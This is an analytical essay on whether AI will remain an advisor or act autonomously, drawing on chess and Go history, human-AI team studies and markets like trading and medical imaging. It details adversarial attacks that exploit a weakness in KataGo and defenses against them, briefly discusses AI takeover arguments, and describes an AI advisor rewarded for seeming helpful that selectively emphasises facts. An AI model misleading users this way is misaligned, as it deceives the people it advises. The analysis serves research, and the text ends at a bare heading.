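Executives, economists and AI researchers often cite chess when they predict whether AI will stay an advisor in other work. They draw conflicting conclusions from much the same history, partly because some focus on what buyers want and others on who finds the better move.

### People want to watch people

In a May 2024 interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said he expected AI to remain a tool. He admitted that nobody knows, but thought chess offered clues about what people will want. He said computers have been better than humans at chess since 1997, yet hardly anyone cares about two computers playing each other, while human chess has grown and people know who Magnus Carlsen is. He concluded that we will be "extremely disinterested in things where there aren't humans in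 the loop".

Scott's facts are roughly right, though 1997 is a little early and the engine leagues have a small following. Inferring the demand for AI in general from the audience for chess is a much bigger step.

Scott also uses "tool" loosely, describing AI as something people will use to make things for one another. An AI that books a flight without asking would fit that description, though under Karnofsky's definition it is an agent. In Every's *Microsoft's AI Vision*, a later interview at Microsoft's developer conference, Scott discussed how agents would become practical and what Microsoft's role would be. He could be right that AI will keep serving people even if it stops asking them to approve each step.

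According to Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, Microsoft had another reason to sell assistants, which it calls Copilots: it wanted to build trust and avoid releasing unreliable autonomous systems too early. That reason gets weaker as the systems improve, whereas a preference for human chess players has lasted through decades of improving engines.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, draws a narrower lesson from the same example. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he told Tyler Cowen that AI would one day write a poem rated 10 out of 10, but that Cowen wouldn't care because readers value knowing that a person wrote it. Cowen promised that he would care, and Altman answered that the greatest chess players are obsessed with beating "that dude sitting across from them" and don't mind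 that AI is better. Most of them do seem to feel that way, though Lee Sedol's retirement from Go shows that not everyone does. According to The Decoder, Altman has also bet that human-made content will rise sharply in value.

In the same conversation, however, Altman said he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI chief executive. He expected AI to run most of a sizable division there within a few years. He thought such changes would come more slowly because people trust other people more than AI, a preference he suggested might be irrational. So Altman uses chess to predict how people will value art and competition, but he doesn't apply it to management.

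The essay *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024) answers Scott directly. It points out that chess is entertainment, so organizers provide what most spectators want. In an ordinary market, a producer with lower costs can take customers from competitors even if most people dislike how that producer operates.

The essay's example is a business in which AI labels data and human oversight adds 10 percent to the cost. One producer replaces the overseers with more AI. If a batch costs $110 with oversight and $100 without it, a buyer who switches to that producer saves about 9 percent. Even if only a tenth of buyers switch, the essay argues, their lower costs will let them undercut the companies that refuse.

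How much pressure this creates depends on the buyer's other costs. If labels make up 5 percent of a company's spending, a 9 percent saving on them lowers its total costs by less than half a percent, and many competitors could manage without that saving. The example also assumes that buyers can check quality for free and that the AI overseers cost almost nothing and catch as many errors as people do. If they catch fewer, the cheaper labels will be less accurate.

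The essay cites fast fashion and eggs from caged hens to show that shoppers put price before principle. But eggs are also a counterexample, because the European Union has banned barren battery cages since 2012 and many shoppers pay more for eggs labelled free-range. Buyers can act on a preference about how something is made if they can see the difference or if the law enforces it. Chess tournaments meet both conditions, because everyone can see who is sitting at the board and the rules forbid engines. Scott doesn't explain what would make the difference visible, or enforce the preference, for a spreadsheet or an insurance claim.

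One chess market also works as the essay predicts. Amateurs who just want the best move now use a free engine instead of paying a master.

### The human and the machine together

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov came to argue that the future of AI was "not so much about machines replacing humans", as TED's *Garry Kasparov on chess, technology and democracy* puts it. His Advanced Chess matches, and later the amateurs' victory in the 2005 freestyle tournament, suggested that people could achieve more by working with machines.

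Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the job market in *Average Is Over*. In an interview quoted by Farnam Street, he said computers were much better than people at chess, but "it's the team that's stronger than either one". For example, he imagined a job reading medical scans in which a computer would do most of the judging and a person would step in when a scan looked unusual.

According to Commoncog's *Average is Over*, Tyler Cowen believes that a human operator improves a machine's results only above a certain level of skill, and that below it the machine does better alone. He thought people who could improve the results would earn very well. According to The Daily Beast's *Welcome to Tyler Cowen’s Future of Genius Machines*, he expected 10 to 15 percent of Americans to become extremely wealthy and most of the rest to see flat or falling wages.

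Cowen's book had allowed for the obvious objection that the teams in chess would lose their lead, as they had by 2017. In the sequence that The Daily Beast quotes, the machine adds hardly anything at first. Experts in the field then fill the gaps in what it can do. Later, operators who understand the program well need only a little expertise in the field, and finally "the humans aren't needed much at all". The American Interest (2013) describes the last stage in terms of jobs, with computers replacing people in middle-wage work and only those who can still add something staying on.

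Cowen's sequence is consistent with his skill threshold, because operators need more skill to help the machine as it improves, until hardly anyone has enough. Anyone who quotes him as saying that human-machine teams will always win leaves out the end of his argument.

His supporters can still argue that the useful period will be longer in other fields. Chess has fixed rules, and both partners can see the whole position. In many jobs, the person has information that the machine lacks, such as what a client really wants or which deadline matters. The argument seems plausible, but evidence from chess can't confirm it, because a chess player has no private information to add.

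After giving up on the partnership in chess, Cowen was still not worried about AI's effects on the workplace in February 2026, and he wanted college classes to spend significant time on how to use it (Hoover Institution, 2026). Learning to use AI can benefit people even if they never improve its answers. His prediction about high earners is less secure, because an employer has little reason to pay a premium to someone who adds nothing to the result.

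### A partnership that ends

Gwern Branwen treats human-machine teams as a step toward machines that work alone. His *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human role shrank in advanced chess, where people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch tactical errors. Later, the engine proposed moves and the person picked one. From about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people contributed mainly by preparing openings.

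The order is right, but 2007 looks too early, since centaurs still outscored lone engines in 2014.

Gwern explains why he expects the same change elsewhere with the example of a driver, who would rather arrive without driving than get good directions from Google Maps. Agents can spread without everyone agreeing, because some users will choose them, and in a competitive market the others will come under pressure to follow. People who rarely overrule a machine also lose the skill they would need to check it.

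Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at, or which experiment to run, learns more from the same effort. AlphaZero's self-play fits this claim, but a program trained that way can still work as an advisor, as Leela does. So even if Gwern is right about how to train the best AI, he may be wrong that its users will let it act.

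Chess players don't fit Gwern's driving example well, because they want to choose the moves themselves. A player who delegated every move would get a better result but lose the reason for playing. Gwern could accept this and reply that few companies do work such as processing invoices because they enjoy it.

In February 2026, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei compared programmers who use AI to chess centaurs, which are teams of a human and an engine. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that an engineer with AI currently did better than either alone, but that this phase might be "very brief". He expected disruption to entry-level office work within "low single-digit numbers of years".

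The history of chess supports the order of events in Amodei's forecast but not the speed, since people went on helping engines for well over a decade. His case for a shorter phase has to depend on how quickly AI is improving at software. Coding agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is evidence for a shorter phase.

Software also has no equivalent of checkmate to show whether the work succeeded. A programmer on Slashdot wrote that most of the job was figuring out what to build, and that customers often supplied almost no specification. An agent can ask the customer questions too, so this doesn't guarantee the programmer a job. But somebody still has to say what the software is for, and notice when a program that passes every test isn't what they needed.

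### People with AI against AI alone

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that top-level chess no longer needs people, but they doubt that the leaders of companies and countries will become unnecessary too. They argue that AI systems with long-term goals that tried to take control from humanity would have to compete with people who have powerful AI of their own, not unaided humans.

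They divide work by how soon someone can evaluate it. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because an engineer can test the design before anyone builds it, and they put winning a chess game in the same category. A ten-year company strategy is a long-term goal because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. Their forecast leaves room for people to delegate a great deal to AI with short-term goals, which may still drive cars or trade shares by itself. This distinction is therefore different from the one between tools and agents.

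Barak and Edelman's main thought experiment compares a company whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisors with a company made up entirely of AI. An AI advisor would explain its proposals in terms the executive could check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a plan that, like an engine's queen sacrifice, could be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman think such plans would rarely be worthwhile, because real events are much harder to predict than chess moves. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model is far better than a simple one over a few days but loses its advantage over longer periods.

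Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, the best-paid leaders would have much higher scores.

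The fact that executives don't all have exceptional test scores is weak evidence about machines. Companies choose executives for many other qualities, and the scores cover only the range of human ability. Strong chess players don't all have exceptional scores either, yet engines beat all of them.

Barak and Edelman also argued in their 2022 essay that AI would be hard to train for distant goals. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. AlphaZero could return to any position and try again, which a company can't do with a failed product. Today's coding agents can complete day-long tasks, so this has proved less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2022. But those tasks are still far shorter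 than the strategies Barak and Edelman had in mind, so their main claim remains open.

A serious problem for the company with the human chief executive is that the human might make it perform worse. In chess, a person who overrules a modern engine usually picks a weaker move. Barak and Edelman themselves suggest in a footnote that advanced chess tournaments stopped because the human half of the team would be superfluous. Their answer is that business rewards deep calculation much less than chess does. That answer works only if the AI's advantage in strategy is close to zero, because with even a modest advantage, human vetoes would do harm on average. A reader of their essay also pointed out that AI needs only one important field where elaborate long-term plans work.

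Sam Altman told Tyler Cowen that an AI would clearly someday run OpenAI much better than he does, although he might stay on for the public part of the role. Nobody has yet fairly tested AI-run companies against human-run ones.

Barak later clarified his view when asked about Gwern's essay. He expected AI systems to specialize, with large models that learn to predict fixed data supplying nearly all of the intelligence. A small addition would turn such a model into a chatbot or an agent. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, he estimated that the predictive model accounted for 99.9 percent of the computing. He did not deny that people would build useful agents, and he did not think humans must always stay in the loop.

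If he is right about that, turning the system into an agent takes as little extra work as it does for a chess engine, which supports Gwern's argument more than his own. We can't tell much about whether an owner will let a system act from how much of the work went into the part that predicts or evaluates.

### Anicker's condition

Anicker warns that chess isn't a typical field, but uses it to suggest which other fields might develop the same way. He argues that people keep their place in a field when others value human participation for its own sake, and will find it much harder to do so when only the output counts. In radiology, for instance, an accurate diagnosis matters most, and patients don't need to identify with whoever reads the scan.

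Anicker traces the difference to what people believe about whoever is doing the work. Spectators care about a chess match partly because they know the players care. They may say an engine wants to win, but they don't think the result matters to it. He expects this to protect human roles in art, sports, religion, friendship and love.

He adds that AI takes over more slowly where skill is hard to measure. People who doubt a chess engine's strength can test it by playing against it, and they will lose. Journalists and software developers have no equivalent of an Elo rating, so they can resist AI for longer by stressing its weaknesses or redefining what their job is about. Anicker thinks AI may never dominate poetry. Altman expects AI to match the best poems but thinks readers will still prefer human poets.

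The condition is hard to apply to jobs that combine the two kinds of value. A patient may want the most accurate diagnosis and also a doctor to talk to. A clinic could use AI to make the diagnosis and employ a person to explain it, as chess broadcasts already use engines to judge the moves and grandmasters to discuss them. That person would still have a job but would no longer make the diagnosis. Even where audiences insist on human performers, they may need very few of them, since a world championship match employs only two players.

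People may also want a human to decide for reasons other than drama or sympathy. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) expects AI to follow the path of chess engines in "fact-based" tasks, including cancer diagnosis. Human-AI teams will be best at first, and later AI alone will be. But he wants people to settle conflicts between values, such as one person's right to play music and a neighbor's right to quiet. A defendant may want a human judge who can be held accountable for the sentence, without caring how the judge feels about it. Anicker could call that valuing participation, but his explanation based on emotional identification doesn't cover it.

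Schneier's line is also hard to draw in practice. A reader replied that self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers, but that a society might still find those deaths less acceptable. Deciding what to do about the deaths isn't a factual matter, even though counting them is.

### Which of these claims can be true together

Each argument combines a claim about what happened in chess with a forecast about other work. The historical record supports most of the claims about chess, so people mainly disagree about the forecasts.

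| Who argues from it | What happened in chess | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | Human events kept nearly all of the audience and money | Buyers of ordinary goods will also care whether a person was involved |
| Cowen | Human-engine teams still had a small lead in 2014 | Many jobs will spend long enough at that stage to affect wages |
| Gwern and Amodei | The teams had lost their lead by 2017 | Other fields will go the same way, and software may do so quickly |
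| Barak and Edelman | Calculation far beyond human ability wins games | It will help much less with long-term strategy |
| Anicker | Human play kept its value after engines became the judges of good moves | Human participation has similar value in art, religion and some other fields |

Scott can be right about what chess fans want while Gwern and Amodei are right about whether humans can improve an engine's play. Spectators prefer to watch Gukesh and Sindarov, even though neither player would improve Stockfish by joining its team. Scott and Gwern disagree about AI more broadly. Scott predicts that it will remain a tool in general, while Gwern predicts that users will generally prefer agents. Anicker's condition could reconcile them if Scott is right about fields in which buyers care who does the work and Gwern is right about the rest, but nobody has measured how much of the economy each group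 makes up.

Cowen and Amodei describe nearly the same sequence and differ mainly in how long they expect people to remain useful. If either is right, Kasparov's claim about human-computer teams is not a permanent rule. Barak and Edelman can agree with Gwern that AI will trade shares and write software by itself. They disagree with him about decisions whose results take years to appear, and chess can't settle that disagreement because a game ends within hours.

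## When advice is worth more than delegation

Scott's concern is whether buyers care who does the work, and Gwern's is human delay and mistakes. One inequality can express both in dollars and show how large each has to be before advice beats delegation. The inequality is a simplification made for this report and does not come from the research discussed below.

### The comparison

Suppose a task takes n decisions and success is worth B. An AI that makes all the decisions succeeds with probability p_a, so delegating the task is worth p_a × B on average. A person who decides with the AI's advice succeeds with probability p_h, but each decision costs w in attention. The person's involvement may also be worth h to audiences or buyers, and it may prevent k in losses worse than simply failing, such as a deleted customer database. Advice is worth more than delegation when

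h + k + (p_h − p_a)B > n w

The cost of running the AI drops out because both arrangements need it.

The table gives two invented cases. In the first, an engine that chooses its own moves wins a chess game 99 percent of the time. A person who consults it wins 95 percent of the time, because they sometimes overrule a better move. In the second, a programmer approves each of the 400 steps a coding agent takes and catches enough errors to raise the success rate from 80 to 90 percent.

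| | Chess game | Software job |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success, B | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| AI alone succeeds, p_a | 99% | 80% |
| Person with advice succeeds, p_h | 95% | 90% |
| Effect of the person, (p_h − p_a)B | −$40 | +$100 |
| Cost of attention, n × $1 | $40 | $400 |
| Advice wins if h + k is above | $80 | $300 |

In the chess game, the person makes the result worse and spends time on it, but a human tournament easily makes up the missing $80. The Geneva prize fund is nearly $180,000 for each of the fourteen scheduled games, and the sponsors would not pay that to watch two engines play.

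The software job needs more from h and k because the 400 approvals cost more than the programmer's improvements are worth. Few customers pay extra for an invoicing program because a person approved every step, so h is close to zero. That leaves k to supply nearly all of the $300, and it may not be that large in a routine job.

The answer depends heavily on n. If the programmer could find the same errors by checking only the 100 riskiest steps, attention would cost $100 and advice would break even without counting h or k.

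Attention is not always a cost, either. For someone who plays chess for pleasure, w is negative, while for Gwern's driver it is positive.

### What a ban on engines changes

Tournament rules make an engine's win worthless to the player who submits it. B is then zero for delegation, though a win the player earned is still worth $1,000, and the comparison becomes

h + k + p_h B > n w

The engine's success rate no longer appears in the calculation, so a stronger engine doesn't change the result. The rules also forbid advice during the game, so p_h now depends on the player's own skill and memory. Against an equal opponent, p_h might be 50 percent. Playing is then worth $500 and costs $40 in attention, before counting h or k.

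A cheat still collects B if nobody finds out. With the same numbers, secretly copying an engine is then worth $990, compared with $460 for honest play. If officials caught one cheat in ten and only took away the win, cheating would still be worth $891. They would need to add a penalty worth more than about $4,300 to make honest play the better choice, which helps explain why FIDE also bans cheats and can revoke their titles.

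The ban itself depends on h, however, because organizers would have little reason to keep it if audiences stopped caring who chose the moves.

### Whether people improve the AI's results

Researchers have measured the difference between p_h and p_a in many kinds of work. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI was an advisor: a person saw its output and then made the final decision. The study measured differences using Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

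Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the stronger partner (g = −0.54), but when the person was stronger, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

Two of the experiments show this clearly because they used the same design and an equally accurate AI. The last column shows the inequality with their results filled in, again with B at $1,000.

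| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | (p_h − p_a)B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −$40 |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +$170 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when it is wrong. Cowen similarly claims that an operator needs a certain level of skill to help at all.

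The same pattern holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the evidence on delegation is much more limited. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

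Teams in that analysis did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. The result is consistent with the 2014 freestyle tournament, where people helped mostly by preparing openings. A company could apply the inequality to each part of a job and delegate only the parts where a person adds too little.

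*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about people. The study analyzed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people got 55.5 percent right, and the language model GPT-4o got 71 percent. People who could talk to GPT-4o scored higher than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored only 39 percent alone, raised people's results by an estimated 16 percentage points. Skill at working with the AI was only moderately correlated with skill at answering alone, which supports Kasparov's view that using a machine well is a separate ability.

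The gains depended on people being able to converse with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann also examined an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and its explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone. Analysis with a chess or Go engine is more like a conversation, because a player can try another move and see the engine's response.

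Most experiments may also have had poor results because participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the research had overlooked ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. It found tentative evidence that studies with such feedback had better results. But freestyle players got feedback after every game for years and still lost their lead over the engines by 2017.

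People have less to add as the AI improves, however well they learn. Since p_h cannot exceed 1, a person can add at most (1 − p_a)B. In the chess example that is $10, so even a partner who corrected every engine mistake would add less than the $40 their attention costs. With GPT-4o, people had room to improve on 29 percent of the questions, and with current models they would have room on far fewer.

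### Time spent on approval

Approval also takes time, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a faster AI can make up for it. Let f be the fraction of the total time that human approval takes. If the rest of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As the AI's speed-up on its own part of the work, s, grows, the speed-up of the whole job approaches 1/f but never exceeds it, where f is the share of the original time spent on approval. Suppose a coding job takes ten hours, two of them for approval. An AI that works ten times faster cuts the other eight hours to 0.8, so the job takes 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times faster. If the AI took no time, the two hours of approval would remain, and the job would be five times faster.

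The law also limits how much time removing the human can save. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* states that eliminating a step that takes 10 percent of the time raises output by at most 10 percent, though the exact figure is about 11 percent, since 1/0.9 is 1.11. Removing the human saves little while the AI is slow, and a larger share of the time as the AI gets faster. In the coding example, removing approval saves a fifth of the time at first, and more than two-thirds once the AI is ten times faster.

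A company can avoid some of the waiting by running several jobs at once, but each job still needs two hours of a person's attention. One person could approve only four jobs in an eight-hour day, however many agents were available.

None of this affects tournament chess or Go, because organizers set the clocks for people and a quick win is worth no more than a slow one. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, given a two-stone handicap, beat KataGo 2–1. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, Shin had five hours for the deciding game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reports that the game lasted 221 moves, so instant replies from KataGo would have saved at most about 37 minutes and gained the sponsors nothing.

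### Who should hold the decision

The inequality takes the success rates as given, but economists have tried to explain where these rates come from and who should therefore be in charge. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model a worker who keeps improving a piece of work until they fail to notice another improvement. If the probability of noticing the next improvement is γ, the worker makes γ/(1 − γ) improvements on average. An automated system relies on judgment built in beforehand, so the economists assume that it notices fewer improvements.

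Small differences in judgment add up quickly. A person with a γ of 0.90 makes nine improvements on average, while a machine that is 10 percent worse at noticing them has a γ of 0.81 and makes only about 4.3. Each of the machine's improvements would have to yield more than twice as much, through better or cheaper work, to match the person's total. This comparison leaves aside the model's discounting of later gains.

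Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because they raise the value of the person's judgment. They note that AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching completely. But their conclusion depends on the machine's judgment staying worse than the person's, and their model excludes the case where it is better. Stockfish already judges chess moves better than any human player. If a coding agent noticed the next improvement 95 percent of the time, it would make 19 improvements where the person makes nine, and delegation would be the better choice by the same arithmetic.

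They also consider a team in which one specialist spots opportunities and another judges what the results are worth. The spotter has to report every opportunity if the judge carries out the work, but only the successes if the spotter does it. When a quarter of attempts succeed and each report costs $8, letting the spotter do the work lowers the average reporting cost from $8 to $2 per opportunity. Both specialists in the model are people, but the saving would also apply to AI, because an advisor has to put every idea to a person, whereas an agent can test its ideas and report only the ones that worked. The saving shrinks as success becomes more common, and the calculation assumes that failed attempts do no damage.

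In an economy-wide model by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass difficult ones to more knowledgeable people. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only assist people. Autonomous AI produces more in total but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, whereas non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable most. Requiring AI to remain an advisor could therefore reduce output and still leave many workers better off, an effect that an inequality about one employer's costs can't capture.

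Keeping the final decision does not guarantee useful advice. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, treat the AI as a consultant whose goals may differ from the user's. In one example, developers reward the AI for seeming helpful during the conversation, regardless of the outcome. The AI then has a reason to stress striking facts over representative ones, and a sensible user may gain nothing even if every statement is true. In the inequality, p_h would fall to what the person could achieve alone, even though the person had used attention to consider the advice. Chess engines largely avoid this problem because their developers keep the changes that win games, whether or not users like the advice.

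### Losses that review can prevent

In the software job, advice is worth more than delegation only if k is more than $300. If an unsupervised agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $500,000 loss, and a reviewer would stop 60 percent of such losses, k is exactly $300 and advice breaks even. k is far smaller in a job where the worst mistake takes a day to repair. The probability of a large loss is hard to estimate because a program can do very well in ordinary use and still have a serious weakness.

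A program that beat a superhuman Go engine but lost to ordinary players is an unusually clear example of when advice is worth more than delegation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the program solely to beat KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

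People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it from the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would almost guarantee a professional the win. Other players have since used the trick to beat several leading Go programs. Shin's win in July seems to have been ordinary Go, since 信報財經新聞 describes the deciding game as a contest for territory without heavy fighting.

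A human supervisor would have needed to know about the weakness to prevent these losses. Players had studied with KataGo for about three years before the researchers found the weakness, and anyone who trusted its 99 percent estimate would have approved the losing moves. The ring is rare in normal play, so k is close to zero for someone analyzing ordinary games, but much larger for a system whose opponents can look for weaknesses.

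Developers can block a known attack fairly easily. An earlier attacker beat a version of KataGo that did no search by tricking it into passing too soon, and a simple restriction on passing stopped this completely. The ring attack was harder to deal with. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that exposed the weakness. The original ring attacker soon won hardly any games, but it started winning again after the researchers trained it further.

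In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others against newly trained attackers. The defended program searched 65,536 steps per move in each test.

| Defense | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training from hand-made positions that contain the weakness | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender against each other | 42% |
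| Replacing KataGo's usual type of neural network with a transformer | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 percent of its games against the program from the nine rounds when that program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096 steps. Still, most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, and people find all of them easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to handle such positions.

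The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has since released networks based on transformers, the design behind most language models, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to the ring, so the new design alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone.

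## Markets where the AI acts, and markets where it advises

A Go player who trusts KataGo when it misjudges a position can lose a game. In other markets, trusting software that is wrong can bankrupt a firm or injure a passer-by, yet people still let software act in some of them. Each of the five markets in the table differs from tournament chess in a way that helps explain whether the software acts or only advises.

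| Market | Who takes the action | Main difference from tournament chess |
|---|---|---|
| Online poker | A person under the rules, sometimes a bot in practice | Winnings come straight from the opponents, who can't see who is playing |
| Electronic trading | Software | Decisions take millionths of a second |
| Driverless taxis | Software, with people advising it | Customers are buying a ride |
| Medical imaging | A doctor, with a few exceptions | A missed disease can kill, and someone is legally responsible |
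| Recorded music | A person, or a generator that a person prompts | No rule keeps the AI out |

### Online poker

Poker players study with programs called solvers, much as chess players study with engines. Given the hands each side might hold and the bets they can make, a solver plays against itself until neither side can gain much by changing strategy. The resulting strategy often mixes actions, such as betting 70 percent of the time with a certain hand, because a player who always did the same thing with that hand would reveal their cards. Programs have also beaten the best players. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 two-player hands in January 2017, and its successor Pluribus won at six-player tables in 2019.

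Poker sites forbid AI help during a hand, but bots play for money anyway. In 2019, partypoker announced that it had closed 277 bot accounts in about four months and seized roughly $735,000, or about $2,650 per account.

Letting a poker bot play on its own is attractive because one person can run it on many accounts. Suppose the bot wins $5 per hundred hands after fees. A person with the same skill who plays four tables at once sees about 300 hands an hour and earns $15. Someone who runs the bot on fifty accounts at the same pace earns $750 an hour until the site detects the bots. Each decision is worth only a few cents, so having a person attend to each one would use up much of the profit.

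Chess cheats gain only if others believe that a human found the moves. Poker bots also have to hide, but mainly so that opponents will keep playing against them. Some players don't mind playing a machine. Around 2011, casinos in Las Vegas installed one that openly played two-player hold'em against customers for money.

Poker resembles chess when there is an audience. Humans play the televised tournaments, and organizers worry about software advising players as well as about bots. After Jonathan Tamayo won $10 million at the 2024 World Series of Poker, other players complained that his friends had used a laptop with poker software beside the table. The organizers tightened their rules the next year.

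### Trading and driverless taxis

Market-making firms have little choice but to let programs trade without human approval, because prices change too quickly. A market-making program offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices, and revises both offers whenever the market moves. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react. If a firm waited for human approval, its outdated offers would stay open, and faster firms would accept them only when the error was in their own favor. Buyers also don't pay extra for a share because a person sold it, and the firm can check its profit every evening.

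Errors in automated trading can still be enormous. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software installation at the broker Knight Capital produced more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, while the firm was trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. US regulators already required brokers to set automatic limits on orders before they reach an exchange, and they fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. A firm is legally responsible for what its software does, but nobody has to approve each trade. People still make slower decisions, such as whether to buy a whole company.

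Driverless taxis also make too many quick decisions for a person to approve. By the end of 2025, Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can request help from a remote worker. The worker acts as an advisor, answering a question or suggesting a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the suggestion.

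Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Such crashes were so rare that the true reduction could be anywhere between 39 and 99 percent, and Waymo has an interest in a favorable result. Regulators' trust also matters. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

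The law can also hold a person responsible for a task that software controls. Driver-assistance software may steer a private car for an entire trip, but the law generally treats the person behind the wheel as the driver. That person has to keep watching even if they almost never intervene.

### Medical imaging and recorded music

US regulators have authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Nearly all mark or sort images for a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. Images arrive slowly enough for a person to read them, a missed cancer may be fatal, and the error may not be discovered for years.

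In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, but in the trial the software estimated the risk of cancer and sent most scans to only one. The reading workload fell by 44 percent, and doctors found 29 percent more cancers.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and indicates whether the patient needs a referral. No doctor has to interpret the picture. The task is narrow, the patient can be tested again in a year, and the manufacturer accepted liability for the device's errors. A company that wanted to replace radiologists would have to insure itself against missing any of thousands of possible findings.

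Music has no such obstacle. Anyone can make a song with a generator and upload it. Deezer, a streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks draw only 1 to 3 percent of its streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties. If that rate still held and AI tracks had 2 percent of all streams, real listeners playing AI tracks would account for only 0.3 percent of the total.

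The number of uploads is a poor measure of demand because making another track costs almost nothing. AI tracks' low share of streams is also weaker evidence that listeners prefer human musicians than it looks, because Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, and most new songs by people also go nearly unheard. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of 9,000 people failed to pick out the AI-made tracks in a listening test.

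*Autonomy in chess vs markets* predicts that live music will stay human, as chess has, while AI will win where buyers can't see how a product was made. Recorded music falls between the two. Listeners may care about the singer, but without a label they often can't tell whether a person is singing.

### How much software work people delegate

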